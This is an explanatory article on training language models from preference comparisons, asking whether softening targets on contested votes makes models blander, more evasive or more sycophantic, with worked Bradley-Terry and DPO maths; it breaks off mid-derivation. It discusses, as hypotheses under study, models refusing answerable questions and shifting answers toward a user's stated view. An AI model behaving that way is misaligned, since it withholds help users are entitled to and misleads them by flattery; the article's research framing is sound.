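# Does softening training targets on contested data make language models blander, more evasive or more sycophantic?

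## How models learn from comparisons, and what the question asks

A language model writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then shape how it replies to people in a second stage called post-training. Part of post-training uses comparisons, in which a judge reads a prompt with two candidate answers and says which is better, and training moves the model toward the kind of answer judges prefer. Judges often agree, but when they split, say, six to four, the standard practice is to record the majority's choice as though it were unanimous. Developers can instead soften the training target, so that a divided vote moves the model less than a unanimous one. Depending on how the training works, softening might make the model blander, more evasive or more eager to agree with its user, or it might only make the model less overconfident.

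The method is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained software on their choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the technique to OpenAI's GPT-3, using data from a team of 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting model, InstructGPT, reflected the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves. They left open how such a model performs where people disagree about what it should do.

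Comparisons are now only one part of post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two others: imitation of example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. A program cannot check the answer to a contested question, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre. In most of the popular public datasets, a strong language model now judges the answers instead of a person, though according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

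### From ten votes to one label

Suppose a user asks whether their city should ban cars from its centre. Answer A argues for a ban because it would make the air cleaner and the streets safer. Answer B argues against it because it would hurt shopkeepers and people who cannot walk far. Ten judges read both answers, and six prefer A.

A comparison consists of the prompt, the two answers and the judgement. Its vote share, written p, is the fraction of judges who prefer the first answer, here 0.6. A comparison is contested when its vote share is near one half, whether the split comes from values, taste, carelessness or a vague prompt. Ten judges is more than usual. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets: MultiPref, with four judges per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. By the paper's criterion, which sets aside pairs that drew only ties or slight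 preferences, judges diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The developer must now turn ten votes into a number for training. A hard label follows the majority and is 1 if A won or 0 if B won. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1, most naturally the share of annotators who favour A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*.

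Soft targets are not new. Christiano and colleagues stored each judgement as a distribution over the two clips. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, and "equally good" put half on each. If the rater said the clips could not be compared, they left the pair out of the data. They did not have to decide how to combine the judgements of ten people who each made a clear choice but disagreed with one another.

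### The reward gap

To learn from such numbers, training needs a rule that connects the quality of two answers with the chance that a judge prefers one of them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score, or reward, r, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, called the reward gap, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

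The scores come from a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. The developer trains it on many thousands of comparisons (Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts) until the gaps between its scores fit the labels as well as they can.

Running the formula backwards gives the gap that reproduces a given vote share exactly: the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

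| Vote | Hard label | Vote share | Reward gap that reproduces the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 1 | 1.0 | no finite gap |
| 9 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 7 to 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 6 to 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 5 to 5 | needs a tie rule | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second column, majority labelling gives the car-ban comparison a label of 1. No finite gap yields a probability of 1, so training on that comparison alone would keep widening the gap. In practice, other comparisons counteract this, and developers stop training early, commonly after a single pass through the data. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a judge answers at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however wide the gap.

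### What a 6 to 4 vote loses when it becomes a 1

A binary label most obviously discards the margin of the vote. A vote of six to four and a vote of ten to nil produce the same label, so nothing later in training can tell them apart. By contrast, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) points out that a developer who keeps the soft label can always recover the binary one by applying a threshold.

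Other fields that rely on panels of judges have the same problem. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), on software that identifies emotions in recorded voices, notes that plurality labels erase minority responses and need an outside rule for ties, and that a model can look wrong for choosing an emotion that as many listeners chose as the labelled one. A majority can also arise by chance. If the public were evenly split on cars, ten judges drawn at random would still produce a majority about three times in four, and the label would record it as a 1.

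Judges often also rate how much better the preferred answer is, for example "slightly better" or "significantly better". Developers usually discard these ratings and keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, as Lambert describes for interfaces with an eight-point scale. Meta used the ratings to train Llama 2, requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger, but dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

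A developer could skip aggregation and enter the ten votes as ten separate training examples. In theory this is equivalent to using a soft target, because the same gap, 0.41, best fits both a single example with a target of 0.6 and a set of six examples labelled 1 and four labelled 0. In practice, however, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels favoured one answer about as firmly when judges had split as when they had agreed, and that training on every individual vote did not fix this.

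The vote share loses information too, because it doesn't record how strongly each judge felt. A gap of 0.41 could mean either that all ten judges found the two answers nearly equal and picked almost at random, or that six were strongly for the ban and four strongly against. Fang and colleagues criticise the Bradley-Terry model in general because it can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. They propose a reward model that predicts a spread as well as an average for each answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead proposes several reward functions, each with its own trained model. In this example, six in ten of the functions would give the higher score to the answer favouring the ban, and four in ten to the answer opposing it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the problem as one of voting, with hard and soft labels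 as two common ways of combining the judgments of people who may legitimately disagree.

### From the reward gap to the model's answers

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to change what the language model writes. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process, including the comparisons, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

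Left to itself the process would chase the score wherever it led, including into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and train the new one to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the reference model.

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this distance, so a larger beta keeps the trained model closer to where it started. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model within the range of answers where the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, so that the model does not collapse onto a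 single high-scoring answer.

At the optimum of this trade-off, training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e raised to the power of the reward gap divided by beta. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either car-ban answer and the reward gap is 0.41. With beta at 1, the trained model is 1.5 times as likely to write A as B, which matches the judges' six-to-four split. With beta at 0.1, it is about 58 times as likely. So even when the reward accurately reflects the judges' split, the trained model can end up arguing for the ban almost every time.

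Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Rafailov and colleagues say that a model should know about a misconception that half of people share, but should not assert it in half of its answers. The share of judges who vote for each side does not by itself determine how often a model should take that side.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a shortcut that developers now use widely. Because the best solution ties the reward gap to the change in the model's odds, developers can infer the gap from how far those odds have shifted from the reference model's, without a separate reward model. They train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and beta still controls the drift. Plain DPO, as Lambert notes, gives every pair equal weight, so the car-ban comparison counts as much as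 one on which nobody dissented.

In either method, a developer can push the model less strongly toward the majority's choice in a contested comparison. The developer can set the target at the vote share, 0.6, or over-soften by setting it closer to one half, for example at 0.55. Down-weighting keeps the label at 1 but reduces the comparison's influence on training, to nothing if the pair is dropped. A target of 0.5 pulls the reward gap toward zero, whereas dropping the pair leaves the gap wherever the rest of the data has put it.

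### The four predictions

Each of the four predictions concerns the text that users eventually read, and each starts from a plausible intuition.

If softening makes models blander, their answers on disputed matters will still engage with the question but will say little that is specific or committed. The reasoning is that a model no longer pushed firmly toward the case for the ban or the case against it will settle on remarks about the many factors a city must weigh. Models trained on hard labels sometimes did something similar. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's mistakes. A fair test therefore has to measure how blandness changes relative to models trained on hard labels.

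Evasiveness means not answering a question that could be answered, by refusing, deflecting or changing the subject. Intuitively, softening could encourage this. If neither side of a dispute earns much more reward than the other, a model gains little by taking a side, and declining may be safer.

Sycophancy is shifting an answer toward the user's stated or implied view without evidence that justifies the shift. If the comparisons push the model less toward either position, a cue such as "as a shopkeeper, I think the ban is madness" might determine its answer, and a keen cyclist might get the opposite one.

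The last prediction is that softening would help by reducing overconfidence. A model is overconfident when it expresses or assigns more certainty than its accuracy justifies. A hard label records a six-to-four vote as a certainty, while a soft target records it as 0.6, so a model trained on the soft target might learn to treat close calls as close. That certainty could be the probability a reward model assigns to a preference or the certainty expressed in an answer's wording, and improving one may not improve the other.

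By the definitions above, a single answer cannot be both bland and evasive, because a bland answer engages with the question and an evasive one does not. An answer that flatly tells the shopkeeper the ban is madness may be sycophantic but is hardly bland. Across many answers, though, one model might be evasive about abortion, bland about car bans and sycophantic about tax. Reduced overconfidence can accompany any of these outcomes. It can also occur alone, as when an answer reports that opinion is divided and still lays out the best case for each side in detail. It is also possible that all four predictions fail, and that softening the targets on contested comparisons changes nothing a user would notice.

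## What makes a comparison contested

If six of ten judges prefer an answer that argues for banning cars from the city centre, the split could have several causes. The judges may hold different values, with some caring more about clean air and others about access to the shops. They may agree about cars but disagree about how long an answer should be, or several of them may have skimmed the text. The soft target is 0.6 in every case, although its effect on the model is sensible in some and harmful in others.

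| Cause of a six-to-four vote | Example | What a target of 0.6 does |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of values | Judges weigh clean air against access differently | Pushes the model less hard toward the majority's position |
| Difference of taste | Some judges like a detailed list, others two sentences | Pushes the model less hard toward one style and leaves its opinions alone |
| Underspecified request | Each answer addresses a different reasonable reading of the prompt | Gives a weak lesson about which reading to choose and none about asking the user |
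| Factual error that some judges missed | Four judges did not notice that an answer was wrong | Penalises the error too lightly |
| Careless or unstable judgement | Some judges would choose differently next week | Predicts the next vote well, but may understate how much better one answer is |
| Near-equal answers | The answers are two versions of the same idea | Correctly keeps the reward gap small |

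Several of these causes can affect a single pair, and researchers cannot tell which from the vote count alone. They have to read the pairs, ask judges for their reasons or have them judge the same pair twice.

### What judges disagree about

Zhang and colleagues found that judges disagreed on 39% of the pairs of answers in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and read samples of those pairs to work out why. Most of the prompts in both datasets came from real chatbot users. For MultiPref, 189 people directly compared about 10,000 pairs of answers. For HelpSteer2, roughly 1,000 workers in the United States scored individual answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between the scores.

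The researchers identified ten causes, in four groups, from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
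| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient. In a HelpSteer2 example of an underspecified task, a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the database in the first person, while the other imitates its command line. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and underspecification influence more than 75% of disagreements.

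None of the ten categories is politics. Conflicts of value are most likely to appear among the refusals, where judges may disagree about what a model should help with. In MultiPref, between 20% and 41% of diverging pairs have at least one of the three relevant causes (safety, complying versus refusing, and two ways of refusing). The range is wide because the causes overlap, and 41% is the sum of their separate shares. In HelpSteer2 the share is only 4%. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, which probably explains much of the difference. Even among the refusals, one example is about acceptable ways to discipline a pet.

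Softening every contested comparison in these datasets would therefore mostly affect what a model learns about length, layout and how to read a vague request. The car-ban pair, where judges split over public policy, is unusual. A developer who deliberately collected comparisons on political questions would get a different mix, and one who recruited judges from many countries might too.

Strong opposition is also less common than the headline figures suggest. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some judges significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

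These frequencies depend on the researchers' reading of the pairs. When three of them independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.59 and 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A reader can usually find a plausible reason for a split, whether or not that reason influenced the judges. The taxonomy also has no category for judges who were not paying attention. Its "errors" are mistakes in the answers, which judges may overlook or weigh differently.

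### Answers with little between them

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements on each pair of answers to open-ended requests. The votes were often widely spread, which the researchers attributed to such requests having many good answers.

The answers can also be nearly the same. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the replies formed two main clusters, the larger of which compared time to a river. Across 100 open-ended requests, a model's answers to the same request were usually very similar. A developer who draws both answers from one model may therefore be asking judges to choose between near-duplicates.

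When judges hardly notice a difference between two responses, a target near one half is accurate, and a hard label would teach the model to exaggerate the difference. An even vote can also reflect opposing tastes. Jiang and colleagues found pairs of similar overall quality on which individual judges had quite different preferences. Letting judges answer "about the same" helps to separate the two cases, because indifferent judges no longer have to choose one response.

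### Votes that might change

A split can also come from how people judge. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons so judges had to uncover the words with a mouse pointer as they read. Three people judged each pair. Judges often skipped the ends of answers, especially of the answer they went on to reject, so they could easily miss a mistake in a final paragraph.

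Skimming did not explain the disagreement, however. Judges who agreed had read 58% of the words, and judges who disagreed had read 57%. Those who disagreed read slightly more slowly and had more often gone back and forth between the two answers, which suggests they found the choice difficult.

The same person may make a difficult choice differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

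| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some changes may not have been reversals, because a participant could also have moved to "about the same". With so few people and comparisons, the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless built and tested their reward model on only the 291 pairs with strong preferences.

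This instability can produce a contested vote even among judges who all lean toward the same answer. Suppose each judge picks that answer with probability q on any given day. The chance that a judge makes the same choice twice is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. Ten judges with q at 0.8 would split eight to two on average, but about one time in eight the favoured answer would get six votes or fewer. The repeat rate for slight preferences implies a q of about 0.71, which raises that chance to about one in three.

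In some cases there may be no leaning at all. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether human feedback reflects genuine preferences, draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave answers that were barely related. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the respondent has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. The paper distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind.

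Their first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where one person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

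Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases, or 57%, as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected all 44 because the scores disagreed, so the 57% does not measure how common non-attitudes are among judgements in general. The cases also involve scores rather than comparisons, and a person whose score for an answer falls from 87 to 54 might still prefer it to the alternative both times.

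The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system would be, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. About 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

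The researchers then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the outcome. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority view on whether it was harmful, first using everyone and then only the more consistent half. They report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, but their detailed results list only 17 reversals, about 11% of the 150 requests. Another 11 requests changed when only the less consistent half remained. Together, the two counts make up about 19% of requests, close to the published figure.

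Their measure of consistency also has a weakness. It counts raters as inconsistent if their scores vary widely within a theme such as self-harm. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests ranging from benign to dangerous, so a careful rater who told them apart would also give varied scores. The reversals show that the choice of raters can change a majority label, but not that the remaining raters' labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward models trained on the data.

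### Disagreement as noise and as signal

Whether a developer should soften a contested comparison depends partly on whether it has a right answer. Dawid and Skene's influential 1979 model assumes that it does. Xu and Jurgens (2026) explain in *Beyond Consensus* that the model gives each item one hidden true label and each judge a personal error rate, and estimates both from the full set of votes. Under this model, when judges disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake.

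On this view, the vote share is usually the wrong target. Suppose one of two answers is better, there is no prior reason to favour either, and each judge independently picks the better one 80% of the time. After a six-to-four vote, the odds that the majority is right are (0.8 / 0.2)^(6 − 4), or 16 to 1, so the target should be 0.94 rather than the vote share of 0.6. If judges are right only 60% of the time, the odds fall to 2.25 to 1 and the target to 0.69. Using the vote share as the target would discard much of the evidence in the first case and some of it in the second.

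Evidence suggests that judges do make mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues, which found that people gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, explained their labels, and later reviewed their own and each other's explanations. The review showed that apparently legitimate differences of opinion often concealed errors.

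Other researchers object to looking for a single right answer where people reasonably differ. In *Position*, a paper on variation in human labels, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) separate annotation errors, such as misread instructions and stray clicks, from variation that comes from ambiguity or subjectivity. Better guidelines can reduce the errors, but Xu and Plank argue that developers should preserve the other variation for its own sake, because it represents the plurality of human values, whether or not it makes a model more accurate. Where a single decision is unavoidable, they point to courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

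In the taxonomy from Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 25% of disagreements involved pairs in which the answers contained errors. Xu and colleagues support their case by reading that figure as the share caused by pure annotation error, but it puts no upper limit on how many votes were careless or unstable. There is also limited evidence that votes depend on who the judges are. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of toxic behaviour online rated requests as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal participants rated them as less harmful. Together, personal traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% once the researchers allowed traits to interact. The researchers point out that most of the variation lay between requests, which left little for traits to explain.

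Repeated judgements offer a more direct test. If people keep to their own judgements over time but disagree with one another, the disagreement is probably real. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), when annotators rated the similarity of the same two texts again after a delay, their scores never moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. They agreed with one another much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, judging similarity is a different task from choosing a preferred answer, and the ten people who gave their preferences again after three days were far less consistent.

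The test can mistake unclear instructions for a conflict of preferences, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one judge always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be consistent, and the test won't show that clearer instructions might have resolved their disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that having judges repeat 5% of their items adds only about 5% to the cost.

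The two camps also want different things from the target. The vote share is a sensible estimate of how the next judge will vote, whatever caused the split, because carelessness and indecision will affect that judge too. But the cause matters a great deal if the aim is to teach a model which answer is better. Reward models are trained to predict judges' votes, and developers then use them to teach language models which answers are better.

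### When four in ten judges reject a fact

Suppose a user asks whether humans evolved from earlier species. Answer A says yes and summarises the fossil and genetic evidence. Answer B says that humans have always existed in their present form. Six of ten judges prefer A. The vote on the car ban split the same way, so both comparisons get a soft target of 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41.

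For the car ban, that gap at least reflects a division over what a city should value, but here it reflects how many judges accept a well-established finding, not how likely the finding is to be true. If a developer set the target by the evidence, at 0.99 or above, the gap would be at least 4.6. Softening the target to the vote share would make the model's preference for the correct answer far weaker than the evidence warrants.

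A hard label gives the right result in this example only because the majority was right. If the vote had gone four to six, a hard label would have trained the model strongly toward the false answer, and the vote share would have done so more weakly. The Dawid-Skene approach could also fail, because it assumes that judges make mistakes independently, and people who reject evolution often share a religious upbringing or sources of information. If judges are assumed to be 80% accurate, it would turn a four-to-six vote into a probability of 0.94 for the false answer. Xu and Jurgens note that when a difficult question is decided by majority vote, the real experts may be outnumbered.

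The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the vote, such as reference works or specialists, to settle the factual part. The four dissenting votes may still be useful, because some of those judges may accept evolution but have disliked answer A for being condescending or too long. de Langis and colleagues had judges choose a reason after each comparison, with options including "More Accurate" and "More Concise". With such records, a developer could collect a separate comparison between two answers that make the same accurate claim in different tones. Softening would then affect how the model addresses people who doubt evolution, without making it less likely to say that evolution happened.

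Many questions combine the two kinds of dispute. Whether schools should teach religious accounts of human origins alongside evolution depends partly on biology and partly on what people want from education. A soft target for the whole comparison would weaken what the model learns about both. To avoid this, the developer has to decide which parts are settled. If the developer treats an open scientific question as settled, the model learns false certainty. The opposite mistake gives a well-supported answer no more credit than its share of the vote.

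## What a softened target does during training

Whatever target the developer chooses for a contested comparison, it affects the model only through the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the target and that training tries to lower. The usual loss for comparisons is cross-entropy. If g is the reward gap the model currently assigns between answers A and B, and p is the target, the loss on that comparison is

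L(g) = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g)).

Here σ(g) is the predicted share of judges who prefer A. With a hard label of 1, the second term disappears, and the loss keeps falling as the prediction rises.

### Where the push stops

Each training step moves g against the slope of the loss, which is σ(g) − p. Suppose the target for the car-ban comparison is 0.6. If the model predicts that 50% of judges prefer A, the slope is negative and training widens the gap. If it predicts 70%, training narrows the gap. The push changes direction where σ(g) = p, or

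g = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the same gap, here 0.405, that reproduces the vote share. The slope rises steadily with g, so there is only one such point.

The loss on a contested comparison never gets close to zero, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe of soft labels in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. At a target of 0.6, the lowest possible loss is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 a model would get by predicting an even split. A developer who watches only the loss could conclude that the model has failed to learn a contested pair when it has fitted the pair perfectly.

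### When softening makes a difference

Ten separate car-ban votes and a single target of 0.6 give the same average loss, as well as the same best-fitting gap. Six of the votes contribute −ln σ(g) and four contribute −ln(1 − σ(g)), so their average is exactly the formula above. Every gradient is also the same if the ten votes enter training together. A developer who already trains on every judge's vote therefore gains nothing, in expectation, by switching to the vote share.

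Training on the vote share instead of majority labels makes a difference even for a model that cannot memorise individual pairs. Suppose ten people judge each of many similar comparisons about car bans, and they are drawn from a public that favours one side six to four. That side wins the majority in about 79% of the comparisons that do not tie. A model trained on the majority labels would fit a share of 0.79 and a gap of 1.34, more than three times the gap that matches a six-to-four split. More judges would make the error larger, because with a hundred per pair the favoured side would win about 98% of the time.

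Most datasets offer no vote share because they either use a single judge per pair or publish only the aggregate result, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Suppose 1,000 similar pairs have one judge each, and 600 labels favour the ban. A model that learns only what the pairs have in common will fit a share of 0.6, although every label is hard. A model that memorises the pairs will instead push the gap for each pair toward the extreme that its label favours. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) warn that a true share of 0.8 can easily look like 1 when there are few votes. Three independent judges, for example, would all choose the favoured answer about half the time. A softer target protects against this kind of memorisation.

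However, a softened target cannot guarantee good predictions on new pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual vote, and the models still had firm preferences where judges had split. The loss is lowest when a model's prediction matches the vote share, so the problem must lie in how the models fitted the data or generalised from it. For a new pair, a reward model has to predict from the text alone that judges will disagree.

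Softening targets too much changes the result even when a developer trains on every vote. Label smoothing, one of the techniques Wang and colleagues use, replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 1 − α and α. If α is 0.1 and the labels record majorities, every pair gets a target of 0.9, which is much too high for a six-to-four vote. If the labels record individual votes, the average target for the car-ban pair becomes 0.58 and its gap falls to 0.32. Christiano and colleagues assume that judges answer at random one time in ten, which has the opposite effect. They add these errors to the prediction instead of the label, so the gap has to rise to 0.45 to reproduce a share of 0.6.

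### How hard each method pushes

DPO has no separate reward model, so g is the gap implied by the change in the language model's own odds:

g = β × [ln(π(A) / π(B)) − ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B))].

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training writes answer A, and π_ref(A) is the reference model's probability of writing it. Two further quantities make the methods easier to compare:

ρ = σ(g) and ρ′ = σ((2p − 1)g).

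The first, ρ (rho), is the predicted share of judges who prefer A, the majority's choice throughout. The second is the same prediction with the gap multiplied by 2p − 1, which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a six-to-four vote and 0 for a tie. Every method in the table raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, or does the reverse if the push is negative.

| Method | Push toward A | Gap at which the push ends |
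|---|---|---|
| DPO with a hard label | 1 − ρ | None |
| Conservative DPO | p − ρ | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| Geometric weighting | (2p − 1)(1 − ρ′) | None, unless p = 0.5 |
| Soft IPO | Proportional to p − 0.5 − g | p − 0.5 |
| Hard label with margin m | 1 − σ(g − m) | None |
| Hard label with the gap clamped at c | 1 − ρ up to c, then 0 | c |
| Dropped pair | 0 | No push at any gap |

Conservative DPO puts the soft target into the cross-entropy loss, so its push is the slope derived above with the sign reversed. Geometric weighting comes from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. It replaces each answer's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, and the algebra reduces to shrinking the gap by 2p − 1. For a six-to-four vote, the first three methods push as follows:

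| Current gap | DPO with a hard label | Conservative DPO | Geometric weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.07 |

At the first step, both soft methods push one fifth as hard as ordinary DPO. Conservative DPO stops pushing once the model's implied preference matches the vote share, and it pulls back if the gap grows further. Geometric weighting keeps pushing in the same direction, so it is a form of down-weighting even though its formula contains the vote share. Once the gap passes about 2.5, it pushes harder than ordinary DPO, whose push has nearly died away by then. A developer cannot reproduce geometric weighting by training on votes one at a time, because the weight depends on the whole vote. The paper's experiments also give it a larger beta than ordinary DPO, to restore the push on clear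 pairs, so comparisons between the two methods reflect the difference in beta as well as the label.

A developer can also down-weight labels according to the model's current prediction. *ROPO* (2024), a method for noisy preference data, adds a term to the DPO loss whose gradient is scaled by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability the model assigns to the labelled preference. That term gives little weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction. This helps if the label was a mistaken click, but it also discounts well-founded dissent.

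Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, replaces cross-entropy with a squared error. With a soft target, the loss is

(g/β − (2p − 1)/(2β))²,

so training drives the gap toward p − 0.5. That is 0.1 for a six-to-four vote and 0.5 for a unanimous one. Under DPO, by contrast, a comparison with a hard label has no finite optimum, whatever the value of beta. The drift penalty therefore loses its hold on exactly the comparisons where the labels leave no doubt. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because reward models, in practice, do not fit hard labels completely.

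Margins based on preference strength require a wider gap on some pairs than on others. If strong preferences get a margin and contested comparisons get none, the contested ones lose influence only relative to the others, since their own push is still 1 − ρ. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) combines margins with a noise scale for each prompt and divides the gap by that scale. In the model that motivates the method, more noise brings the predicted vote closer to one half without changing the gap. A six-to-four vote therefore fits either a gap of 0.41 with a noise scale of 1 or a gap of 0.81 with a scale of 2. The correct gap can't be determined from the vote, although the wider one would move the language model much further.

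Clamping treats contested and uncontested comparisons alike unless the developer sets a different ceiling for each. With a single ceiling of 2.2, a lone pair with a six-to-four split and a hard label ends at the same gap as a unanimous pair.

### What a target of one half does

At p = 0.5, conservative DPO's push is 0.5 − ρ. According to *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, this forces the likelihoods of the two answers to be balanced. The formula for g shows otherwise. The push ends when ρ is 0.5, which requires g to be zero, and g is zero when

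π(A) / π(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B).

When the vote is even, the trained model keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers, so they end up equally likely only if they started that way. For example, if the reference model was nine times as likely to write the case for the ban as the case against it, the trained model is too.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They also adapt DPO to two older statistical models that give ties their own probability. In one of them, from 1967, a tie pulls the gap toward zero from either side, more strongly than a target of 0.5 does. With their settings, the pull at a gap of 1 is 0.37, compared with 0.23 for conservative DPO.

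Training usually starts from the reference model, so the gap g is initially zero and a target of 0.5 has no effect on the first step. The target pulls g back toward zero only once other comparisons begin to move the odds. Under geometric weighting, an evenly split pair has no effect whatever the gap, which amounts to dropping the pair. Meta dropped such pairs for Llama 3's DPO training, keeping only those where judges rated one answer better or significantly better. Without the pull of a 0.5 target, the gap on a tied pair can grow large. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that models trained only on clear preferences mostly predicted shares near 0 or 1 for tied pairs they had not seen.

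### Why a soft target can still produce a firm answer

Even a small reward gap can have a large effect when beta is small, and the training objective shows why. For a single prompt, training seeks the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

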